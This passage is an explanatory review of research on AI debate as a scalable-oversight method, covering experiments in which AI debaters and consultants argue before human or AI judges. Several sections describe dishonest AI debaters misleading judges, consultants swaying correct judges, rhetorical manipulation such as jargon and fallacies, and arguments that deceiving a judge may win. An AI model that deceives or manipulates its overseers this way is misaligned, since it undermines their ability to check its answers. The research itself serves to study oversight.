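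Other findings in the paper are less reassuring. When models could choose a side after reading a description of a judge with opposite values, they tended to pick the judge's side over their own. When GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for both sides of a question, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the model's belief, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards these qualities could therefore favour the argument the model doesn't believe.

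### Why correct answers win in group discussion

Research on group problem-solving is much more hopeful. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. In Moshman and Geil's *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), 9 percent of students working alone solved a version of this task, compared with 75 percent of groups.

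Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether such groups simply follow their most confident member. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, they gave individuals an argument against their own answer to a reasoning problem, without any signs of confidence. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues more generally that people are better at judging other people's reasons than at producing good reasons on their own.

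That is a large truth advantage, and it appeared without an opponent. The result probably differs from the AI experiments because the answers were demonstrable. Someone who understands the card puzzle can point out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and the listener can confirm this by thinking it through. To assess a claim about chemtrails or a piece of trivia, the listener needs outside facts and often has to take the persuader's word for them. In terms of the earlier calculation about rebuttals, people discussing the puzzle can accept most genuine arguments and reject most bogus ones, while people in the conspiracy discussions accepted both at similar rates.

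Also, the person arguing for a wrong answer in these groups usually believed it. A persuader who knew the right answer and wanted to hide it might have been more successful, particularly one who could write 300 words in a second.

Group members can also object. A person talking to a single AI has to raise every objection alone, and may not bother. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that took the opposite side. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many people thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

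People may argue harder over a question of fact that matters to them than over exercise times. Still, the finding suggests a weakness in consultancy, where the judge's questions are the only check on the consultant, whereas a debate adds an opponent whose reward depends on objecting.

### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to the world?

Most of these experiments paid people to spend several minutes reading an AI's arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that assigned some of its 3,160 participants to a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably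 overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't make people sit through such conversations.

The effects also faded in the 2026 experiments. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Linch rates current AI systems between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to experiments with such contrived set-ups.

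These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots are about to swing elections, but they are less reassuring about oversight. A judge reads the arguments as part of the job and gives a verdict straight afterwards, before any effect has had time to fade. The experiments are closer to that situation than to everyday life. However, the experiments may still exaggerate how easily a careful judge would be misled, since a judge could take more than a few minutes and look things up. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers had a financial incentive to answer correctly, and Claude still misled many of them, but the rules barred them from searching the web.

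## Do people judge more accurately after watching two AI systems debate?

The quiz takers whom Claude misled had nobody to point out its errors, whereas a debate gives an opponent a reason to do so. In most experiments, debate has made judges more accurate, with the largest gains where they could check some of the evidence themselves.

### The first experiments

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found in two experiments that reading short debates did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. People wrote the arguments. Judges could skim the text for a limited time and also read a case for each of two answers. Each side made a single argument in the first experiment and could also reply in the second.

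Michael and colleagues then allowed longer debates and hid the story from the judges, who saw only the passages that debaters quoted. With people as debaters, judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5 percent, since some questions had doubtful answers. A more careful judge could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but a smaller share of those in consultancy.

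Judges' accuracy varied a good deal. The best two, who both co-wrote the paper, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90 percent. This fits Irving and Askell's hope of finding superjudges, although picking out the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates how much better they are. When judges gave an answer a probability of 95 percent or more, they were right only 88 percent of the time.

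Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when AI systems did the arguing. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after AI debates and 80 percent after AI consultancy, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as human debaters did, and 35 percent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for humans. AI consultants were also bad at defending wrong answers, so their judges had less need of an opposing debater to point out errors.

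*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with newer AI debaters, again with a hidden story. People who read the debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the question and the two answers. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

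They also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by having a debater write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. In the simple model of a verdict, the debate result suggests that the truth advantage grew with the debaters' skill, as proponents of debate had hoped.

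### What the hidden text does

These experiments rely on information asymmetry, meaning the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. A story the judge hasn't read provides many questions that only the experimenters and debaters can answer.

Debaters can also quote the story, which makes honest arguments easier to recognise. In Khan and colleagues' version, software checks whether the quoted words appear in the text and shows the judge the result.

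Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned ship. The dishonest debater quotes a line in which the captain admits to being afraid of the crew. The honest debater quotes the next line, in which the captain laughs and says the fear passed years ago. Because both quotations are verified, the judge can see that the second undermines the first. Without verification, the dishonest debater could reply that the second line doesn't exist, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe without being able to check.

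The AI debaters in Michael and colleagues' study may have given judges so little help because they rarely quoted. They also differed from the human debaters in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotations.

This set-up has a serious limitation, because a judge who hasn't read the story could still understand it perfectly well. People supervising a far more capable AI system might have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered directly, using weaker language models in place of human judges. On tasks without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. It could even make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters,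 or was the same model. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helped on code and logic tasks only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The high scores on stories hidden from the judge show that a judge can learn the truth about a document from two opposing debaters. They are weaker evidence that debate helps with questions where nobody can verify a debater's claims.

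### Judges who already had opinions

Readers of an obscure story have no opinion about it beforehand, so we can learn little from these experiments about the effect of prior beliefs either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people do have opinions. Each judge consulted either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single adviser arguing one side.

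Judges were right about 70 percent of the time after a debate. Compared with consultancy, debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The debaters mostly presented conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. The accounts that won deltas on ChangeMyView used a different style.

On COVID-19, debate's advantage over a single adviser was about three times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptical ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). It also arose partly because mainstream judges did somewhat worse with a single adviser, when their odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times those of sceptical judges. After a debate, the two groups did about equally well, with an odds ratio of 1.10. These results don't support the idea that people with mistaken beliefs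 resist correction. They are better evidence that debate can help people on both sides of a public controversy than that it helps either side more.

### When half the judges start out wrong

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment is the closest test so far of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. Each participant went through these steps:

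1. They chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two more specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements, or questioned one copy acting as a consultant.
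4. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States limited an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then decided supersonic travel wasn't viable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

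Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no hidden document or verified quotations, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. About 690 people took part across five conditions. Carro and colleagues kept 507 responses after removing people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and balancing the number who started with true and false general beliefs.

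Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51%) | 39 (49%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
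| Debate | 92 | 38 (41%) | 53 (58%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, judges with a true general belief | 47 | 29 (62%) | 33 (70%) | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Debate, judges with a false general belief | 45 | 9 (20%) | 20 (44%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

A consultant corrected people who were wrong about as often as a debate did, because half the consultants were arguing for the truth. The opponent in a debate mainly helped by stopping people from being misled. Of the people who were right to begin with, consultants talked 44 percent out of their answer, while only 11 percent changed their minds after a debate (last column).

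The two groups started 10 points apart, which makes the main comparison harder to interpret. A group with more wrong answers has more room to improve, and some of its members would improve just by guessing again. But in the debate group, people who started out wrong switched answers more than three times as often as people who started out right. If they had switched at random, the two rates would have been about the same.

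The table also gives a way to put both groups on the same starting point. If a is the share of judges who are right at first, c the share of wrong judges who are corrected and m the share of right judges who are misled, then

**accuracy afterwards = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × c**

At the rates in the table, a group that started at 50 percent would reach 62 percent after debate and 49 percent after consultancy. This assumes the rates would be the same for a group with a different starting point, which is plausible for a 10-point gap but untested.

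The statistical evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the two headline results suggest. For human judges, Carro and colleagues tested whether accuracy improved from its starting point under each method, but they directly compared final accuracy only between two versions of debate. A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in another doesn't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy (95 percent confidence interval −6 to 24), and that the improvement was 19 points larger (about 2 to 36). So debate probably did better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

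A further difference worked against debate. Participants could question the consultant, but they could only read the debates.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions by having some participants read one debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. After reading about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. But the interval around that figure runs from 49 to 67 percent, so the result is also consistent with guessing.

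### Which predictions about prior beliefs held?

These human judges showed no sign of a backfire effect. Of those who held a false general belief, 13 moved to the right answer and 2 moved away from it.

The results fit well with judges partly updating their beliefs. Among judges with a false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20 to 44 percent, but they were still wrong more often than right.

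Those judges gained 24 points, compared with 9 for judges with a true general belief, because they had twice as many wrong answers to correct. Both groups corrected about one wrong answer in three, so the larger gain doesn't show that debate works better on people who are mistaken. Biased assimilation should have made the mistaken judges harder to correct, but they weren't noticeably harder. With only 18 and 36 people to compare, though, a moderate bias could easily have gone undetected, and neither group's gain is statistically significant by itself.

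The prediction that uncommitted judges would gain more than committed ones remains unconfirmed. Judges who began with low confidence gained about 4 to 5 points more than those who began with high confidence, whichever cut-off Carro and colleagues used. This fits the prediction, but chance could explain a difference of that size (all p > 0.15). The test was also weak because Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. Few of these judges were as committed to their views as debate.org voters were to their politics. Rahman and colleagues' judges probably held firmer beliefs, but that experiment compared people by which side they were on, not by how firmly they held their opinions.

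On issues that divide people more deeply, debate may change fewer minds. In *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), participants explored controversial topics through either a debate among several AI personas or a search system that presented two opposing stances. The debate did not significantly increase attention to opposing views, as measured by eye-tracking, or move people away from what they already believed. It did reduce the influence of people's general tendency towards biased thinking. These conclusions come from a 2025 revision that reanalysed all the data with a new method, which is a reason to treat them as provisional. The experiment also measured changes in belief, not accuracy, so a participant who rightly kept an opinion would count as unmoved.

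### Confidence and panels

Debate verdicts would be more useful if judges knew when they were right, and in Carro and colleagues' data they did to some extent. Across a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61 percent of verdicts were correct, compared with 75 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Keeping only these more confident verdicts would mean discarding nearly three quarters of the total.

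Judges' confidence is much less informative when there is no opposing debater. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73, the largest increase for any single-judge method, while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68. Someone who looked only at confidence would have concluded that consultancy worked better.

Combining several judges helped a little. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debate and 63 percent afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised those figures to 46 and 65 percent. In the experiments these judges came from, about 59 percent of individual verdicts were correct, so voting seems to have added roughly four to seven percentage points.

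Those averages combine groups with very different results. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83 percent of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but only 42 percent of the time where most had started with a false one. Majority voting can't correct an error that most voters share, which is also a problem in the theory of juries.

Discussing a debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to defend a different answer. Accuracy went from 54 to 57 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

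### AI judges

The original proposal allowed a model to do most of the judging, but the evidence for AI judges is mixed.

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play judges with the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters had information about the judge's persona, these AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. However, the debaters were also GPT-4o, so the judges may already have had the same information as the debaters, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges who know less than the debaters.

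Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates that people had read. Some were given no instructions about what to believe. Others were told to hold either the true or the false general belief, but to revise it if they heard strong reasons. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate.

| AI judge | No belief assigned | Assigned the true general belief | Assigned the false general belief |
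|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

When models had no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Smaller open models did worse after reading debates. The clearest case was Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent.

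When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became even less accurate after a debate. This resembles the backfire effect, which human judges didn't show, but the models may simply have been playing the part they were given. With a consultant, Sonnet's accuracy instead moved towards chance. It fell from 92 to 75 percent when the assigned belief was true and rose from 11 to 21 percent when it was false, as if Sonnet was deferring to whoever was talking.

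Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of the relevant facts were probably in these models' training data, so an unprompted model could gain little from a debate, and a clever argument could mislead it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the AI judges had no access to the hidden stories, started near chance and improved a great deal. If this explanation is right, the two sets of results would be consistent. Given these results, a developer can't assume that an AI judge benefits from debate because people or other models do.

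Using panels of AI judges mostly didn't help, and enlarging them from three to seven members brought no reliable gain. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent, because judges in the minority tended to give in. Without forced consensus, minority judges assigned the true belief gave up a correct answer in 26 percent of cases, while those assigned the false belief adopted the correct answer in 18 percent. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58 to 64 percent. It isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas mattered.

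### When the judge knows that the AI is usually right

In nearly all of these experiments, each side is equally likely to be right. Outside the laboratory, judges often know which answer the AI system would give by default and that this answer is usually correct. This gives them a prior belief in that answer, and the more reliable the system is, the stronger the evidence they need to reject it.

Such a judge can look like a good overseer without catching any errors. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people chatting with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either people or the model could alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the experiment and proposes that a simpler strategy probably contributed, in which participants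 answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

A made-up example shows how well this can work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55 percent. The model scores 70 percent, and does equally well on the questions this person knows and the ones they don't. Then

**score together = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82 percent**

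The person and the model together score at least 12 points higher than either does alone, yet the person has caught errors only on questions they could already answer. If the model improves to 98 percent, adding the person raises the score only to 98.8 percent. The remaining mistakes are all on questions where the person has no idea of the answer, which are the mistakes oversight is supposed to catch.

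Conversation may have contributed little to participants' accuracy. In their 2025 preprint, Recchia and colleagues reported that participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. But people may talk longer about questions they find harder, so this doesn't show that the extra conversation misled them.

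In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In one, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a simpler format than debate because neither side replies to the other. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, where an overseer is most needed, but gave no overall advantage.

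In the other experiment, participants could check the model's answers online, and half of them also had the model's guidance on how to research its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage either. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching the web, including the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues stress that these null results concern very simple methods and should not be used to judge scalable oversight as a whole. A full debate would at least have included an opponent with a reason to find web pages that contradicted the model.

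## Can rhetoric still swing the verdict when the other side can answer?

A judge may still prefer a faulty argument because of how it sounds, even after an opponent points out what is wrong with it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University (not the team that ran the quiz with Claude) published the most direct test of this so far. They rewrote one side of a debate to make it more persuasive and measured how much the verdicts changed.

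### Rewriting one side of a detective debate

The debates were about four short mysteries with known solutions. In one, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party and it disappears. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. Colonel Barrow is innocent, but his baggy suit has large pockets.

Two AI debaters each accused one suspect in front of a judge who had not read the story. Each spoke three times, first to recount facts that suited its side, then to make its accusation, and finally to give a rebuttal. Both could draw on the whole story but had instructions not to invent evidence.

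Liu and colleagues then rewrote one debater's last two speeches in one of four ways and left the other debater's speeches as they were.

| Manipulation | What the rewritten speeches do | Shift towards the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treat one early fact as the reference point and keep returning to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Rely on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
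| Jargon | Describe ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Run longer by adding a second reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

In an example of jargon that they gave the model, a witness's discrepancy about time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".

Each manipulation appeared twice on each side of each story, which made 64 manipulated debates. Each story also had one ordinary debate. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

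Testing jargon on both the true side and the false side shows whether it wins votes regardless of which side is correct or just confuses people. If only the false side had used jargon and accuracy had fallen, the jargon might have won votes, or it might have confused people into guessing. Confusion should push accuracy towards chance whichever side uses the jargon, while influence should raise accuracy when the true side uses it and lower accuracy when the false side does.

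The manipulation seems to have influenced the judges. They named the culprit in 51 percent of the ordinary debates. The published counts imply that this rose to about 60 percent when the manipulation was on the true side and fell to about 43 percent when it was on the false side. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues calculated the shift from how often judges chose the debater who spoke first. That was 66.9 percent of the time when the first speaker had the manipulated speeches and 49.7 percent when the second speaker had them. Moving the manipulation from one side to the other changes the result twice over, so the effect on one side is half the difference:

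**shift = (66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6 percentage points**

The pooled shift is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the result for any single manipulation could be, since only about 75 judges saw each one. The four estimates are also too close together to show that one manipulation works better than another.

### How much would 8.6 points matter elsewhere?

Manipulation had little to overcome in these debates, because judges who heard ordinary speeches did little better than chance and so gave the true side almost no advantage. In Liu and colleagues' regression, the manipulation multiplied the odds of choosing a side by 1.44. A judge otherwise equally likely to choose either side would therefore choose the manipulated side 59 percent of the time.

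The same factor lowers accuracy less where the evidence is clearer. Judges of human debates in Michael and colleagues' study were right 84 percent of the time. Dividing their odds of being right by 1.44 would lower that to about 78 percent. This is a rough estimate, because rhetoric may have a weaker effect on judges who can see verified quotations.

The choice of suspects caused part of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious, based on votes from a website where readers try to solve the mysteries. In the necklace story, more readers thought this suspect, the colonel, was guilty than innocent. But in the other three stories, most readers cleared the innocent suspect. In one about a stolen trophy, 582 readers called that suspect innocent and 190 guilty, yet only 51 percent of the judges who explained their verdicts chose the culprit.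 The debate format may have made the cases look more equal than they were, because each side presented its most incriminating facts.

The confidence interval also treats the judges as independent, although they all read debates about the same four stories. It therefore understates the uncertainty about how well the manipulations would work on a new story.

### Does it help to speak first?

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the gap was wider, at 75 percent against 32 percent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

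The design can't separate any advantage of speaking first from differences in how hard the culprits were to identify. The culprit's accuser spoke first in every debate about the necklace and about a missing quarterback, and second in every debate about the trophy and about a missing briefcase. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 66 percent on the necklace, 72 percent on the quarterback, 51 percent on the trophy and 29 percent on the briefcase.

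Six AI models also judged the debates, and their verdicts are slight evidence against the idea that the last two stories were harder. On the ordinary debates, they were right in 8 of 12 cases when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke second and in 5 of 12 when that debater spoke first. But people and models may find different stories hard. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

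Speaking order also complicates the main result. Without manipulation, judges chose the first speaker 70.8 percent of the time. When the first speaker's speeches were manipulated, that share was no higher, at 66.9 percent. Manipulating the second speaker's speeches raised the second speaker's share from 29 to 50 percent. A rough calculation gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 8 to 34 points for the second speaker's 21-point gain and −17 to 9 points for the first speaker's 4-point drop.

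So the whole shift seems to come from the second speaker, who had the last word. Perhaps rhetoric works best when nobody speaks after it. But the second speaker also had more room to gain, and chance may have exaggerated the contrast, since only 72 people judged the ordinary debates.

### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. About 49 percent reported bias in the ordinary debates, where there was none, and 55 percent in the manipulated ones. Of those who read a manipulated debate, only 30 percent identified which side had been manipulated, and only 11 percent also identified the kind of manipulation.

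Judges who identified the manipulated side voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges (p = 0.014). This suggests that recognising rhetoric helps people resist it, but the judges were questioned after giving their verdicts, and those who had already rejected one side may have been more inclined to call it biased. The judges who identified the manipulated side were also no more accurate than the others. That side was right about half the time, so distrusting it was as likely to make their verdicts wrong as right.

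Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that more confident verdicts were more accurate in their debates about science. Experience of judging debates made no clear difference. People who were very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who weren't (42 versus 58 percent), though with so many comparisons this difference may be due to chance.

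Of the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers could analyse, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 77 percent of those were right, compared with 46 percent of the rest. Most of the difference comes from the necklace story, in which the heel marks pointed to the thief. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, those who cited it did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for the clue that distinguishes the suspects may therefore be better than telling them to concentrate on physical evidence, but that clue is hard to identify without knowing the solution.

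Paying attention to physical evidence didn't protect judges from rhetoric. In manipulated debates, judges who cited such evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69 percent of the time. One judge in the necklace case called the argument about the colonel's pockets "more persuasive" than the one about the carpet. That judge had read the version in which the colonel's accuser had the longer speeches.

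### The opponent never answered the rhetoric

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of the six AI judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. Some of the versions they kept strongly swayed the AI judges. In the ordinary debate about the trophy, five of the six chose the right suspect, but none did when the other side used one version of the jargon.

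Because of this filter, the experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical jargon-filled speech. This is less of a problem for studying AI debate than for studying ordinary conversation, because a debater that learns from its victories would also keep the rhetoric that worked.

A more serious limitation is that when Liu and colleagues manipulated one side, they did not let the other side respond to the new speeches. The instructions also gave each debater a fixed summary of the opponent's claim to answer and told it not to use the opponent's wording. So nobody mentioned the third possibility when a debater presented a false choice, or restated the fact in plain language when a debater described something trivial in forensic terms.

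The problem is greatest for verbosity. The longer speeches contained an extra reason from the story, which the opponent never answered. A careful judge should give some weight to a relevant reason that nobody disputes. The 11-point shift therefore mixes the effects of length and extra evidence.

The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway judges who also hear an opposing case, but not that it still sways them after a direct rebuttal, which supporters of debate say an opponent will provide. A follow-up could let the opponent read the manipulated speech and answer it, then compare the shift with the original 8.6 points. If the shift fell to near zero, that would support debate. If it stayed the same, judges would be failing to recognise good rebuttals. The manipulator should also have a chance to reply, since a skilled one might make the objection sound petty.

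### Winning over a live audience

Human debaters answer what their opponents have just said. In *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates*, Zhang and colleagues studied how doing so related to winning Intelligence Squared debates. Each debater gets seven minutes to open and, after about half an hour of open discussion, two minutes to close.

Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. In the debate about millennials, for example, the side defending millennials called them "digital natives". The other side took up the word "digital" and replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies responsible.

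Winners took up more of these points than losers did (p < 0.01), mostly to dispute them. In a sample of 50, the opposing side challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. Four cases were unclear, and in the other 13 the two sides used the same word for different ideas.

A model that used such features predicted the winner correctly 63 percent of the time. The number of words and turns predicted the winner no better than chance, although length is one of the best predictors of success on forums. This is probably because time limits prevent either side from talking for much longer than the other.

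These debates have no recorded right answer, so engaging with opponents may help whichever side does it better, whether or not that side is right. Winners also drew more laughter during the discussion. A quick-witted debater could be good at both jokes and rebuttals, and either might have won the votes.

In a 2019 debate, the audience found one side more informative but moved towards the other. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* (2026), an essay by a former competitive debater and judge, describes how IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. Support for the AI's side fell from 79 to 62 percent, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13 to 30 percent. Natarajan won, although most of the audience still disagreed with him. But 58 percent said the AI's content had been more enriching, and only 20 percent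 chose Natarajan's. In the former debater's view, Natarajan offered fewer facts but framed them better.

Newer models have closed much of that gap. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 percent of 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written which side. The result shows that a model can match practised debaters at winning, but it doesn't show whether the model or the humans tended to win when they were right.

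### If debaters can win from either side, does skill beat truth?

Competitive debating seems to offer an argument against AI debate. Students defend whichever side the organisers assign, and the best teams keep winning. If a good team can win from either side, its skill must matter more than whether its position is true.

People who know competitive debating give some support to this. *Speculations on improving debating* says that debating teaches people to spot fallacies, but that debaters can also become very good at rebutting sensible arguments. The 2026 essay on competitive debating says that in a close round, an eloquent judge could plausibly justify a wide range of verdicts. Fashions in style also change. Around 2021 and 2022, it was fashionable to deliver many hard-to-follow arguments very quickly.

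Tournaments are less comparable to AI debate than they seem. They match teams of different ability, so the difference in skill is large. They also need motions that either side could win, so the advantage of arguing the true side is small or, when the question is mainly about values, hard to define. The more skilful team should win under those conditions. AI debate is meant to use two equally capable debaters on a question with a right answer.

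Judging a formal competition also differs from supervising an AI system. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues write in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that competition judges must set aside their own expertise and decide only on what the debaters present. A judge supervising an AI system should instead use any knowledge that helps.

The study of hidden stories also offers some direct evidence. Michael mentioned in the 2024 talk that its human debaters came from New York University's debate team. They were practised at defending assigned positions, and judges still did better after debate than after consultancy. But the judges could see quotations from the story, and such quotations are rare in a debating tournament.

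Marius Hobbhahn argued in *The limits of AI safety via debate* (2022) that a debater who understands the judge well may do better by deceiving them. Hobbhahn imagined that current physics was fundamentally wrong and that both debaters knew it. The honest debater would have to explain an unfamiliar theory, while the dishonest one could rely on what the judge already believed. A judge who stopped listening early would side with the dishonest debater.

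Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the same reply as Irving and his co-authors, that the opponent would expose the deception. Hobbhahn came to accept much of this. Before explaining the new physics, the honest debater can start with the easier task of pointing out where the old theory contradicts itself. He and Shah agreed that debate depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

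Shah's reply assumes that the honest debater can keep asking questions and that the judge will recognise a contradiction. In the detective debates, each side had one rebuttal and wrote it without seeing the argument it was meant to answer. These debates therefore offer little evidence against Shah, but they show what can happen when a debate is too short or too rigid for the honest side to follow up on its objections.

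Debate may reward dishonest arguments even when the true side wins. In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (2022), Eli Tyre questions the assumption that a debater with the true answer will do best by using correct arguments. Liu and colleagues' results make this a practical concern, because manipulation seems to have helped the true side too. If a debater wins with a fallacy, a reward based on the verdict would reinforce the fallacy even though the verdict is correct.

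### Length and engagement again

The forum research predicted that length and apparent detail would win votes whether or not the answer was true. Verbosity produced the largest estimated shift in the detective debates, which fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the interval just includes zero and the extra words contained extra evidence. At Intelligence Squared, where the rules limit how much each side can say, length didn't predict the winner. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it also lost its advantage, even though its conversations had more turns than the coached debaters' did. Both results fit the idea that length matters most when one side can say more than the other.

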